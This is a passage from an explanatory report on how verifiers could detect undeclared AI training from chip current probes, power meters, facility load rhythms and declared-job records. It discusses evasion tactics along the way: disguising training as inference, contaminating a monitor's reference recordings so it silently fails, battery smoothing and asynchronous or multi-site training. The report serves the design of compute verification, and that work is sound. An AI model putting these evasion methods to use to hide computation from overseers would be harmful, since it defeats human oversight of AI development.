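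The counters are more useful when the suspect is a customer who rents chips from a cloud company. The customer controls only its own programs, and the cloud company reads the counters through software the customer can't alter. This works if the verifier trusts the cloud company, which is plausible for domestic regulation but much less so for a treaty between rivals.

An external meter can also make false readings harder to get away with. Rahman and Tajdari connected a desktop computer to a smart plug and compared its readings with the chip's own. For 13 ordinary workloads, including idling, they found

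P_wall ≈ 0.97 P_chip + 76 W.

If the chip's counters show 300 watts, the plug should read about 367, with a typical error of 38 watts. Some disguises put a heavy load on the computer's ordinary processor, which added more than 100 watts at the plug but didn't show up in the chip's counters. A replayed recording with the right average power would still pass a comparison of the two readings.

### The trace of the optimiser update

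Gargiulo and Kulp avoided the operator's software altogether. Their probe is a Rogowski coil, a loop of wire around the cable that carries current to the chip. A changing current I induces a voltage

v = M dI/dt

in the coil, where M depends on the coil's shape. The coil's electronics turn this voltage back into a record of the current. A steady current induces nothing, so the probe records fast variations but not the average. It therefore can't measure how much energy the chip uses, and a verifier who wanted to limit the amount of hidden work would still need a power meter.

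The variations help distinguish training from inference because training involves extra steps. Inference consists only of forward passes, which run text through the model. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each weight, and an optimiser update, which makes the adjustments.

Unlike the two passes, the optimiser update does only a few operations on each weight but moves a lot of data. Adam, a common optimiser, keeps two running averages for every weight. It reads these along with the weight and its calculated adjustment, then writes back the new weight and averages. If each number takes two bytes, the update moves 14 bytes per weight, or 112 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion weights. An H200's memory can transfer at most 4.8 terabytes a second, so the update takes at least 23 milliseconds. The arithmetic circuits are idle for most of that time, so the current drops.

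Gargiulo and Kulp found that the update is quieter than the other stages and has more of its signal at low frequencies. The stages differ most clearly below 200 Hz, and almost all of the signal lies below 20,000 Hz, so their probe was much faster than it needed to be. When they reduced the data from about 10 million readings a second to 38,000, accuracy fell only from 97 to 95 per cent.

The recordings covered 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion weights. Each model ran inference and three kinds of training, with ten recordings of each, which gave 680 traces. Another 250 traces came from 25 non-AI workloads, such as sorting and copying data. A random forest first classified each trace as AI or non-AI work, then classified the AI work as training or inference. It was right 97 per cent of the time on models it had not been trained on, while always guessing the most common answer would have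 been right 55 per cent of the time. The inference traces covered only the processing of prompts, not the generation of answers, so the test left out most of what a server does for its users.

In a further 680 traces, Gargiulo and Kulp disguised training as inference in four ways. For three of the disguises, a forest that had learned from the other disguises still detected at least 99 per cent of traces. For the hardest, it detected between 48 and 88 per cent. They then added a rule that looks directly for the optimiser update, using the depth of the deepest dip in the trace:

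d = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average of the current signal) / (median of the signal).

The value of d is near 0 for a steady forward pass and was typically 0.68 for the hardest disguise. The rule relabelled a trace as training if d exceeded a threshold of roughly 0.3 to 0.5, depending on the detector, and most of the signal in the dip was below 10,000 Hz. The frequency condition keeps the rule from misclassifying a moment of idling as an update. With this rule, detection of the hardest disguise rose to at least 98 per cent.

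The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent, so a 90-day run would take 125 to 290 days. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart worried that a state could make training look like inference by slowing it down about 20 per cent. The measured slowdowns are larger, but they come from only four disguises on one chip, and someone who tried more might find one that slows training less.

### Learning what training looks like, or checking the declaration

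Both random forests learned from labelled examples of training and other work, then classified new recordings. A verifier could train such a forest without the operator's help by running the examples on its own chips. But the forest would then also have to work on the operator's chips, and against disguises the verifier has not thought of.

As an alternative, Scher and Thiergart proposed giving an inspector temporary access to the operator's code to watch an approved job run and record, for example, its power draw. The inspector then no longer needs the code, and the monitor only has to check that later readings stay close to the recording. Baker and colleagues suggest making such recordings on the verifier's own hardware, which would spare the operator the visit but bring back the problem of differences between chips.

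Kimpson tested this alternative on an H200, with a model of 168 million weights. The declared work consisted of reading prompts, generating text and idling. Kimpson fitted an isolation forest, a standard method for finding unusual data, to recordings of this work alone. The forest splits the recorded windows at random values of random features until each window stands alone. An unusual window takes fewer splits to isolate. If n is the average number of splits for a window and c the number expected for a typical one, the score is

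s = 2^(−n/c).

A typical window scores 0.5, and one that needs two-thirds as many splits scores 0.63. Kimpson set the alarm threshold at 0.629, the score that 5 per cent of windows exceeded in separate recordings of declared work. The monitor scored a new five-second window every second and raised an alarm when at least three of the last five windows exceeded the threshold.

On the test day, Kimpson hid 192 episodes of training, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, among declared inference. The recording cut four of them short. The monitor detected the other 188, although 47 of these began while an alarm was already on. For those that set off a new alarm, the median delay was 3.0 seconds. The monitor raised one false alarm in more than eight hours of idling and none in 28 minutes of text generation. That is too little text generation to establish a low rate, and the true rate could be as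 high as six an hour.

A classifier that Kimpson trained on labelled recordings from the same chip did almost as well, also detecting all 188 episodes, with three false alarms during text generation. The main advantage of checking against declared work, more than its accuracy, is therefore that the detector doesn't have to learn from examples of cheating.

The labelled approach performed poorly when the classifier came from another study. Kimpson applied two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's forest to recordings that included three runs in which training shared the chip with inference. The version fitted with examples of disguised training caught all three runs, but also labelled every window of ordinary prompt-reading as training. The version fitted without them did so in only 2.4 per cent of windows, but missed one of the three runs completely. The comparison is a little unfair to Gargiulo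 and Kulp, because Kimpson's equipment sampled and filtered the current differently from theirs.

However, checking a chip against a declaration can show only that it is doing something undeclared, not whether that work is AI training. Kimpson's monitor was in alarm 99.8 per cent of the time when the chip did undeclared work that had nothing to do with AI, and its scores for such work were about the same as for training.

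The margin was also narrow. Declared work scored between 0.39 and 0.68, and everything else between 0.66 and 0.71. An operator who serves many models to many users would have to declare far more kinds of work than Kimpson did, which would probably widen the range of permitted scores, but nobody has measured by how much.

### When the reference recording is wrong

The monitor's reference recordings define what it counts as permitted work. Some are used to train the forest on declared work, and others to set the alarm threshold. Kimpson corrupted each set to test the effect.

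If a declared job is missing from both parts, the monitor raises an alarm whenever the job runs. When the reference contained only text generation, for instance, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the time the chip was idle. This makes the monitor useless, but the verifier at least notices the problem.

The failure goes unnoticed if a job is missing from the recordings used to fit the forest but present in those used to set the threshold. Kimpson tested this with idling. The forest scored idling as highly unusual, which raised the threshold to 0.786, above the scores of hidden training. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes of hidden training and raised no alarms on text generation or idling, so to the verifier it would have looked like a working monitor at an honest site.

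An operator could cause a silent failure deliberately by training while the inspector records. The threshold is the score that 5 per cent of windows exceed, so it rises to the scores that training produces once training makes up about 5 per cent of the threshold recordings. Kimpson found that 18 windows of training alongside 340 innocent ones were enough to stop the monitor detecting the hidden run that most resembled declared work. The forest also never flagged a separate fine-tuning run when training made up 7 per cent of the forest's own recordings. In both cases, alarms on declared work became rarer, so the verifier would have had no reason to investigate.

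One safeguard is to run some known training on the chip and check that the monitor flags it. This exposes the mistake with idling, because that monitor flagged only 0.17 per cent of ordinary training, while a sound one flagged 100 per cent. But it wouldn't expose the 18 contaminated windows, because the monitor affected by them still flagged more than 99.6 per cent of ordinary training while missing the better-hidden run. The verifier therefore needs test cases that resemble declared work as closely as a clever cheat's training would. That means anticipating some disguises, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

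The verifier must also ensure that nothing else runs during the recording. Kimpson compares this to inspecting nuclear warheads against a template, where the hard part is proving that the template is a real warhead. Scher and Thiergart concede that inspectors may find it hard to be confident that the code they are shown is the code running.

The inspector would have to record on several days. A reference that Kimpson made from a few minutes of text generation on a single day flagged 29 per cent of the same work on other days. The inspector would also have to return whenever the operator made a major change to its software or models.

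### What the verifier gains and pays for being close

Kimpson and colleagues expect a meter that a verifier could realistically add to an existing data centre to take about 10 readings a second. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe takes a million times as many. The power supplies between the chips and the meter also smooth out fast changes. If a chip's power falls by two-thirds during a 23-millisecond optimiser update, a meter that averages over half a second would show a drop of about 3 per cent for that chip. If only one chip in a hundred is training, the reading for the whole site would drop by about 0.03 per cent. A probe on one of the training chips records the full dip, whatever the other chips are doing.

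But that probe reveals nothing about the other chips either. The verifier could put one on every chip, or choose m chips at random. If a hidden run uses a fraction q of all the chips, the probability that at least one probe is on a chip in the run is

1 − (1 − q)^m.

If a hidden run uses 1 per cent of the chips, 300 randomly placed probes give a 95 per cent chance that at least one is on a chip in the run, whether the site has 30,000 chips or a million. This works only if the operator can't tell which chips have probes, because it could otherwise avoid using those chips for the run. The verifier might have to fit identical housings to all the chips and leave most of the housings empty, which reduces the number of sensors needed but not the installation work.

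Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, even 300 probes would raise about 800 false alarms a day. At Kimpson's sampling rate and two bytes per reading, they would also record about 10 terabytes a day.

Probes are harder to install in a large data centre than in these experiments. The H200 in both probe studies was a plug-in card with its own supply cable, which a coil can go around, although Kimpson's coil missed the current the card drew through its slot. In many servers built for large training runs, the chips sit on a shared board and have no such cable. Baker and colleagues say that precise measurements of individual chips may require changing the server's design to add a connecting piece between each chip and its power supply. One sensor per rack would be much easier to install but would measure the combined current of dozens of chips, and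 none of the three studies tested a probe there.

A fast probe also puts the operator's secrets at greater risk than a slow meter does. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which attackers used physical signals from chips to recover the structure and even the weights of AI models. An operator might therefore refuse a probe that takes 10 million readings a second. The two sides could agree on 38,000 readings a second, which was nearly as good for detecting training. But nobody has established how much an attacker could learn at that speed.

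Baker and colleagues suggest reassuring the operator by letting it oversee how the sensors are made, scan each one for hidden parts and take a random sample apart. The verifier would also need to protect the sensors from the operator, with regular inspections and enclosures that reveal tampering. Gargiulo and Kulp think their method would probably require the verifier to monitor the site continuously in person.

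## Where facility readings fail to separate training from other work

Few operators would welcome a fast probe on their chips, so a verifier would rather measure the facility's total power, its heat and how its load varies over time. All three measurements can mislead. A site's heat follows its power, so a thermal camera can't distinguish training from other work that draws as much power. Only the pattern of the load might distinguish them.

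### Different work at the same power

Inference is the most common workload that resembles training in facility readings. Mughees and colleagues describe the power needs of the two as comparable. Morrison, Smith and Strubell measured power use during the development of Olmo 3, a family of open language models. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), they estimate that H100 chips generating text drew about 600 watts each, close to their rated maximum of 700.

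Training and inference draw power somewhat differently at the scale of a cluster. Vercellino and colleagues cite measurements from cloud data centres in which training left about 3 per cent of the available power unused at its peak, because all the servers peaked together, while inference left about 21 per cent unused. But a verifier can't count on that gap, since the research they cite also proposed filling it with about 30 per cent more inference servers.

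The load over a day is a better clue, because training keeps the hourly average nearly constant, while demand for public inference usually drops at night. However, a flat load doesn't prove that a facility is training a model, because an operator can fill the quiet hours with non-urgent inference, such as summarising a large archive.

Network traffic could help distinguish serving from training, since a site that serves outside users must receive requests and send back answers. But text uses little bandwidth. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that a rack of 72 GB200 chips can generate about 400,000 tokens (pieces of words) a second with a large open model. At four bytes per token, 300 such racks, which would draw roughly 45 MW, send out only about half a gigabyte a second. An operator could easily fake that much traffic, so the verifier would have to check a sample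 of the answers as well as their volume.

Scientific computing raises a similar problem, because some supercomputers use chips that also run AI models. Morrison and colleagues' own project, for example, used about 4.9 million chip-hours on Frontier, an American supercomputer built for science, to generate training text for Olmo 3. This work used the same building and chips as Frontier's scientific work, but ran different programs. To know what such a machine was running in a particular month, a verifier would need its job records and some way to check them.

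Bitcoin mining is easier to rule out. The mine at Rockdale draws enough power for fifteen of the 45 MW threshold runs, and its thermal image doesn't show what it computes. But modern mining machines use chips that can perform only one calculation, so an inspector walking through the halls could see that they weren't training a model. The inspector would have to return, because an operator could later replace some machines with AI chips without changing the site's load. Between visits, the verifier could compare the power reading with the mine's bitcoin income, since the blockchain records mining rewards publicly.

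### Innocent loads that pulse like training

The tracker described earlier detects any slowly drifting rhythm, so it can mistake other work for training. Kimpson and colleagues tested how serious this problem is in an appendix. They gave the verifier eight measures of each five-minute trace, including the tracker's score, and three decision rules. The first rule adds up most of the measures with equal weight. The second, logistic regression, learns the weights from examples. The third is a random forest that uses the shape of the waveform.

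All three rules separated simulated training from simulated inference perfectly. Kimpson and colleagues then set each rule's threshold to give 1 per cent false alarms on inference and tested the rules on 200 traces of each of seven other loads. The table gives the share of traces that each rule classified as training.

| Load | Training? | Equal weights | Logistic regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
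| Complete training steps whose results the program discards | No | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Calculating weight adjustments without applying them | No | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Non-AI program with a training-like cycle | No | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Power controller that switches up and down | No | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Inference requests in regular bursts | No | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Training mixed half and half with other work | Yes | 100% | 100% | 100% |
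| Asynchronous training with an irregular rhythm | Yes | 59% | 47% | 100% |

All five non-training loads scored as training in at least 97 per cent of traces. This overstates the failure, because three of the five are the training simulation itself, unchanged or slightly altered. The run that discards its results is identical to training by construction, so no detector could distinguish them.

The program that discards its results shows a general limit. A detector's decision depends only on the trace, so two loads that produce the same traces will set it off equally often. A faster meter wouldn't help, because the program still performs the optimiser update that even a probe beside the chip would look for. This limit matters little in practice, since an operator who wants to hide training has no reason to imitate it.

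The controller and the request bursts matter more because an honest site might have them, but the simulated versions are extreme. On a real A100, Kimpson and colleagues found that the chip's own power management produced a rhythm of 0.31 to 0.45 Hz whenever the load varied. The simulated controller moved the load by 30 per cent of peak power, which would require every controller on a site to switch in step. Independent controllers mostly cancel out, so among 10,000 chips their combined rhythm should be about a hundred times weaker, relative to training, than on a single chip. The simulated requests made the entire inference load rise and fall by half at 0.9 Hz, a pattern ordinary users don't produce.

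Kimpson and colleagues also mention more plausible cases. Some operators use separate servers just for reading prompts, and under a steady load these may repeat the same synchronised steps. Bulk inference, such as testing a new model on thousands of questions, may do the same. Many scientific simulations also run in similar steps, in which all the processors calculate one time step, exchange results with their neighbours and start the next.

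In all these cases, the verifier mistakes other work for training because of its rhythm, and the total power can't correct the mistake. A probe beside a chip could, by showing that the work includes no optimiser update. A cheaper option is to list each site's known innocent rhythms, as gravitational-wave astronomers do with instrument noise. The verifier would need access to the site's hardware to compile the list, and would miss any hidden training run whose rhythm was on it.

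A cooperative operator could settle some alarms by pausing the suspected job for a few minutes while the verifier watches the meter. If the rhythm in the power draw continues, something else is causing it. If it stops, the result is less conclusive, because a cheating operator could pause a hidden training run at the same moment.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is training, but most of it looks like inference because the chips spend much of their time generating answers. Only the weight update in each round resembles ordinary training.

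The share of time spent writing answers varies widely. Gholipour et al. (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, measured 49 per cent of each round for one set of prompts and 58 per cent for a version with longer reasoning. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports 84 per cent for a code model and 91 per cent for a mathematics model, with answers of up to 16,000 tokens.

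The larger Olmo 3 reasoning model was at the high end of this range. Morrison and colleagues found that generating answers took about eight times as long as the training step that used them, and consumed 87 per cent of the energy that went into turning the base model into a reasoning model. They call this part of the system "functionally identical to large-scale inference deployment".

The chips that updated the weights drew only 130 to 220 watts each, because they spent about three-quarters of the time waiting for answers. If a 45 MW reinforcement learning run divided its energy the same way, at most 13 per cent of its power, just under 6 MW, would go to chips that could have a training rhythm. A 30 per cent swing in that part would be less than 2 MW, compared with 14 MW for a pretraining run of the same size.

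Total power is misleading here too. According to Morrison and colleagues' totals, building the base model used 1.35 kWh per chip-hour including overhead, while turning it into the reasoning model used about 1.02. A verifier who assumed 1.35 for the second stage would underestimate the number of chips by about a quarter. They would probably also overestimate the number of operations, because generating text requires moving a lot of data from memory for relatively little arithmetic.

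Some reinforcement learning runs in slow rounds. In Gholipour et al.'s test, every update waited until the last answer in the batch was complete. *History Rhymes* describes how chips that finish early sit idle until the longest answer is done. A site's power should therefore fall towards the end of each round and rise at the start of the next. Rounds often take minutes, so this cycle is far too slow for the tracker's frequency range, but even a slow meter could record it. Whether the cycle is regular enough to identify training is an open question.

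Idle chips cost money, so operators have good reasons to eliminate idle time. The Olmo 3 system kept generating answers during updates and loaded the new weights partway through generation. *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a controller that saves energy by setting separate clock speeds for generation and training. With such a controller, the difference in power between the two phases would depend on settings that an honest operator might change at any time.

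Traffic inside the data centre would be better evidence than facility readings. A model that serves users can keep the same weights for weeks, while reinforcement learning sends out new ones after every round. Each copy of a model with 32 billion two-byte weights takes up 64 gigabytes. A network tap between the chips could record these transfers even if encryption hid their contents.

Probes would help only on chips that perform optimiser updates. On a chip that only generates answers, a probe would record ordinary inference. If the same chips generate answers and update the weights, detection is more likely, because Gargiulo and Kulp found that a single update could remain visible even with inference before and after it.

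*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may become harder to distinguish as they converge, and that the distinction may stop being a reliable basis for rules. Reinforcement learning already presents this problem. Two racks could generate identical answers at identical power, but a rule that counts reinforcement learning computation towards a threshold would count only the rack whose answers a training program later uses. A power meter cannot measure how the answers are used.

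### Training without a common rhythm

Ordinary pretraining pulses because all its chips wait for one another. At large scale this is a nuisance for the operator, because one broken chip can halt the whole run. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google DeepMind and Google Research, describes a way to avoid these waits:

1. The system divides the chips into groups called learners, each with its own copy of the model and its own share of the data.
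2. Each learner trains at its own pace and sends parts of its weights to a central program in the background.
3. Once a minimum number of learners have reported, the program combines their weights and sends back the result. It doesn't wait for the others.

The team simulated 2.4 million chips that each failed about once a year. Conventional training that could continue without the failed sections spent 40 per cent of its time on useful work, while a system with 16 learners spent 86 per cent. The resulting models performed about as well as conventionally trained ones, though the real experiments used only thousands of chips. An operator could therefore adopt this method for reasons unrelated to hiding.

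The chips within a learner still pause together, but different learners pause at different times. If a run with one common rhythm swings by A, each of M equal learners swings by A/M, and their independent swings add up to about

√M × A/M = A/√M.

With 16 learners, the 14 MW swing of the threshold run on H100s shrinks to about 3.5 MW. If the learners also run at slightly different speeds, this smaller signal spreads over several frequencies. The Google team didn't publish power readings, so this is only an estimate.

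The three rules detected the asynchronous run in Kimpson and colleagues' appendix in 47 to 100 per cent of traces. But that run still used a single group of chips with an irregular rhythm, so it doesn't settle whether the rules would detect training that abandons synchronous iteration. Kimpson and colleagues exclude such runs from their claims.

Making training asynchronous weakens the rhythm in a facility's power readings but doesn't change its total power or heat. More meters would recover much of that rhythm. A learner needs fast connections between its chips, so it will probably occupy neighbouring racks, and a meter covering only those racks would record the full swing in the learner's power draw.

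### Training spread over several sites

A training run can also be spread across several data centres. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) observes that centralised training has appealed to regulators because it is easy to detect and few organisations can do it. New algorithms need much less communication between chips, which may make it possible to train large models on computers in different places.

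In *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, Epoch AI works through an example of a 10 GW training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first. In *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), it says that Microsoft, Google and other large companies are building connected data centres of about a gigawatt each, which could share one enormous run. A verifier would easily notice any of these sites.

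Total power, heat and rhythm are all weaker evidence when a run is smaller or divided among sites. The 45 MW threshold run, divided equally among twelve sites, draws less than 4 MW at each. That is about 0.3 per cent of the load New Carlisle could draw, and the swing at each site is just over 1 MW.

If the sites exchange results after every iteration, they have to keep the same rhythm, including its irregularities. A verifier with accurately timed records from all twelve sites could then look for a shared pattern, even one too faint to see in any single record. But long-distance training generally avoids such frequent exchanges. In DiLoCo, the method Google's asynchronous system builds on, learners combine their weights only once every H steps. This cuts the data they send by a factor of H, and it would also remove most of the shared rhythm.

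Sites training one model together must still exchange some traffic, or they would be training separate models. A complete copy of a model with a trillion two-byte weights is 2 terabytes, which takes nearly three minutes to send at 100 gigabits a second. Regular transfers of that size between two data centres are only a reason to look further, because backups can produce them too.

When a training run is split across sites that belong to different cloud companies, each company may see only a small, permitted job. Rahman and Tajdari cite an argument by Seferis and Fist (2025) that a verifier can detect this splitting if someone can classify the work on every host. The verifier would also have to combine the companies' reports and recognise that several customers were really one, which depends more on contracts and payments than on sensors.

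### Many jobs behind one meter

Even a large AI developer uses relatively little of its computing for final training runs. Morrison and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that these runs accounted for 10 to 23 per cent of research computing costs at three companies. For two of them, MiniMax and Z.ai, Epoch AI took research spending from documents the companies published before their stock-market listings. Most of the remaining research computing went to experiments, failed runs and other development work. In the Olmo 3 project, development took 82 per cent of the chip-hours, excluding those used to generate training text.

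A meter at such a site records the combined power of hundreds of jobs. Neither total power nor heat can distinguish ten permitted 4.5 MW runs from one forbidden 45 MW run, but the rhythm of the power swings can to some extent. The 45 MW run, if on H100s, swings by about 14 MW at a single frequency, while each smaller run swings by about 1.4 MW. If the smaller runs swing at different frequencies, the spectrum has ten weak lines instead of one strong one.

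But a line shows only a run's current size, not how long it will last. After nine days, a 45 MW run on H100s has done about 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of what it would do in 90 days. At that stage it looks exactly like a shorter run that is about to end. The verifier therefore has to follow the same line for weeks, and the line may jump whenever the developer changes the batch size or restarts after a failure. The verifier could mistake two successive permitted runs for one long run, or an interrupted long run for two permitted ones.

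Kimpson and colleagues list as a limit of their method that it will also detect fine-tuning and small training runs, even if the rules permit them. Measuring the size of these runs requires estimating their energy use, and that estimate only loosely bounds how much computation a dishonest operator could have done.

Metering parts of the site separately would help distinguish training from other work. A 45 MW run is less than 4 per cent of the load at a 1,240 MW campus but 90 per cent of the load behind a meter that covers 50 MW. If the run is spread thinly across the campus, every meter records the same cadence, and comparing them should reveal the run.

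A timetable of declared jobs would help even more. If the operator lists when each run starts and stops and how many chips it uses, the verifier can check whether the lines in the spectrum match. The verifier would then have reason to suspect a strong line that matches no declared job, but not a hundred small lines that match the timetable.

### Storage that evens out the load

Many data centres already have batteries, capacitors or software that smooth their power draw, and grid operators want more of them. According to Mughees and colleagues, a site's power can drop almost to its idle level, 20 to 25 per cent, within seconds during a training run. Storage between the chips and the grid discharges during the peaks and recharges during the dips.

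For a load that switches between two levels ΔP apart, spends a fraction D of each cycle at the higher level and repeats every T seconds, the store has to hold at least

E = D(1 − D) ΔP T.

The power draw of the threshold run on H100s swings by about 14 MW. With D = 0.65 and one cycle a second, smoothing out that swing requires storing 3.2 megajoules, or 0.9 kWh, per cycle. A small home battery holds several times as much energy. The difficulty is power, because the store must deliver about 5 MW during the computing phase and absorb 9 MW during the exchange, nearly eight million times in 90 days. If it loses 10 per cent of the energy on each cycle, the losses average about 0.3 MW, less than 1 per cent of the run's power.

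Some of this equipment comes with the chips. To smooth the load, NVIDIA puts capacitors in the power supplies of its GB300 racks that store about 65 joules per chip. Under the assumptions above, a GB300 that draws 2.12 kW would need about 145 joules to flatten a one-second cycle, so the capacitors alone could remove at most about half the swing.

Larger energy stores also serve other purposes. Uninterruptible power supplies keep a data centre running through a grid fault until its generators start, and Mughees and colleagues report that battery storage increasingly also limits how fast the site's load changes. Grid operators have reason to want both. In Texas, they recorded 26 occasions between January 2023 and September 2025 when more than 100 MW of computing load dropped off after a disturbance. The Texas proposal to bar repeated swings above 10 MW, and the 25 MW limit in the Midwest, would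 push data centre operators further towards using batteries this way, though neither rule requires a perfectly flat load.

Partial smoothing may not be enough to hide training. Kimpson and colleagues simulated equipment that suppresses a band of frequencies near the training cadence. When the equipment removed half of the power swing at the centre of the band, the tracker detected nearly as many runs as before. When it removed 90 to 100 per cent between 1.0 and 1.2 Hz, detection fell to between 45 and 63 per cent. The simulated runs made up 90 per cent of the AI load, so less smoothing would probably hide a small run at a large site.

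Energy storage large enough to flatten the load completely would erase the rhythm in power draw at the main meter, but it would change total energy and heat only slightly, through storage losses. An honest operator may install the same equipment to meet grid requirements, so a flat load is not evidence of cheating.

The swing still exists on the other side of the store. If P_store is the power the store delivers, negative while it recharges, then

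P_chips = P_grid + P_store.

When P_grid is constant, P_store has to change by exactly as much as P_chips. Kimpson and colleagues therefore suggest placing a second meter between the store and the chips or on the store itself. Either position works well for a battery that serves a whole building or a row of racks. If the storage is inside the racks, as with NVIDIA's capacitors, the meters have to be there too, which requires many more of them and is more intrusive.

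A second meter does not help when software gives the chips extra work during the pauses, because the power then stays high at the chips themselves. At the 100 MW-scale cluster mentioned earlier, smoothing software removed the training pulses completely. The verifier would then need evidence other than the rhythm of the power draw, such as network traffic or readings from a probe fast enough to distinguish the extra work from the training.

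### The growth of inference

A large AI load used to be fairly good evidence of training, because few companies had enough users to keep tens of thousands of chips busy. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) shows how quickly that changed at OpenAI, whose computing capacity grew from about 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Research and training took more than half of its computing in 2024 and about half in 2025. If the split was also even at the end of 2025, inference alone took up about 0.95 GW, more than the company's entire capacity a year earlier.

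Inference capacity is growing faster than computing power in general. Epoch AI estimated in a November 2026 *Data Insights* entry that the world's capacity to run AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Demand may be growing faster still. In May, Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing roughly tenfold a year and inference capacity 3.4-fold, but called these estimates highly uncertain.

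Suppose a verifier is monitoring a region with 20 unexplained AI loads of 50 MW, 10 used for training and 10 for inference. If the number of training sites doubles and the number of inference sites quadruples, the region will have 20 training sites and 40 inference sites. The chance that a randomly chosen load is used for training falls from a half to a third, even though the verifier has twice as many training sites to find.

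Many of these loads are also unrelated to frontier developers. Epoch AI estimates that frontier labs do not use most of the world's AI computing power. A large new load could belong to a cloud company with thousands of customers, or to an ordinary business running its own models.

The daily cycle in power draw may also become less useful. Agents can work through the night, and if demand exceeds supply, operators will have work queued at every hour. Inference sites would then run close to full power around the clock, as training sites do.

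## From a sensor reading to a finding of violation

A flag means that a reading resembled training by more than a set threshold. Before accusing anyone, the verifier needs to know how often innocent sites produce such readings and roughly how many sites are guilty. At the false-alarm rate that Kimpson and colleagues chose, 1 per cent per five-minute window, each innocent site raises about three flags a day. If all 96 sites in Epoch AI's database were innocent, they would together raise about 276 flags a day, or 100,000 a year.

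### The chance that a flagged site is guilty

If a share π of all sites hides a training run, and the detector has a detection rate D and a false-alarm rate F, the chance that a flagged site is guilty is

πD / [πD + (1 − π)F].

Suppose a verifier meters 500 sites that have all declared inference, but five are secretly training. These numbers are hypothetical, as are the ten look-alike sites in the last row of the table. The detection and false-alarm rates come from Kimpson and colleagues' simulations.

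| Test | Guilty sites flagged | Innocent sites flagged | Chance that a flagged site is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One five-minute window, no disguise | 4.8 | 5.0 | 49% |
| One five-minute window, strongest disguise | 1.4 | 5.0 | 21% |
| One day, strongest disguise | 4.4 | 0.5 | 90% |
| One day, strongest disguise, ten innocent sites that pulse like training | 4.4 | 10.5 | 29% |

Adding up the evidence over a day helps a great deal, but the 90 per cent figure depends heavily on the number of sites cheating and the false-alarm rate. If only one of the 500 sites is cheating, the figure drops to 64 per cent. The false-alarm rate is uncertain. Kimpson and colleagues give a range of up to 0.44 per cent, and a rate that high would lower the figure from 90 to 67 per cent.

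The verifier also has to keep watching. If it starts a new one-day test every morning, an innocent site has a 31 per cent chance of being flagged at least once within a year. About 150 innocent sites would be flagged, compared with at most five guilty ones. A single continuous test would avoid this, since its false-alarm limit holds however long it runs. But months of innocent readings would drive the accumulated evidence so low that a disguised run starting later might take a very long time to raise it again.

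Flags on several days are stronger evidence if the false alarms are random. They don't help with the ten look-alike sites, which set off the detector every day, as a real training run would. For those, the verifier needs a test that fails for different reasons. Another meter on the same cable wouldn't help, because it would flag the same look-alikes. Suppose a second sensor detects 90 per cent of training runs and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the look-alikes (again, illustrative rates). Among the sites that both sensors flag, about 3.9 are in violation and 0.5 are not, so the chance that a flagged site is in violation rises from 29 to 88 per cent.

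### What each step after a flag adds

Baker and colleagues would start with a request for clarification. They note that arms control studies have found permanent consultative commissions useful for this. If the answer doesn't settle the matter, the verifier can investigate that site more intensively than would be practical at every site. The operator has to bear some of the cost, which gives it a reason to keep its records in order.

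The choice of a second sensor depends on what is suspected. For a possible undeclared site, *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) recommends combining power data with satellite and aerial surveillance. It estimates that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 MW, which a utility would notice but could not identify as AI. A building may look ordinary from above but draw a suspicious amount of power, or the reverse. At a declared site, a network tap or a probe beside the chips would be more useful, because it can record evidence of weight updates.

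Records let the verifier check whether the declared work explains the time that the chips were busy. In one of the methods that Baker and colleagues describe,

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation),

where utilisation is the share of peak speed that the work achieves. For example, 32,000 H100s provide 69 million chip-hours over 90 days. Suppose the operator declares 5 × 10^25 FLOP. At 40 per cent utilisation, that work takes 35 million chip-hours, and half of the total has no explanation. At 21 per cent, the average in the *EngGPT2* run, it takes 67 million, and almost nothing is missing. An honest operator with slow software can therefore look like a cheat. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help such an operator reach the expected efficiency, perhaps with compensation.

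An inspection shows what hardware is there, but even a correct chip count doesn't show what the chips computed earlier. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, since this needs no new technology. Inspectors could also look for hidden power cables and unmetered generators, and check that the cooling equipment is in proportion to the metered load. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities during construction to rule out hidden rooms, and Baker and colleagues propose the same for data centres.

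To find that out, the verifier can re-run randomly chosen pieces of the declared work on chips it trusts and compare the results. Agreement is evidence that the operator did the work and that it produced the declared model, which no power or heat reading can show. However, a dishonest operator might design code or data that passes the comparison without the original computation, so the verifier also needs tests for this. Re-running the declared work also can't reveal undeclared work. Detecting that requires an independent measurement of how much the chips did in total, which a power meter can help provide.

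In an emergency, the verifier could demand that the operator switch off some or all of its clusters during the investigation. This would stop any violation on those clusters, but at a high economic cost. Baker and colleagues also consider partial penalties for ambiguous findings, to keep states from splitting a large violation into small, doubtful ones.

### Error or malice

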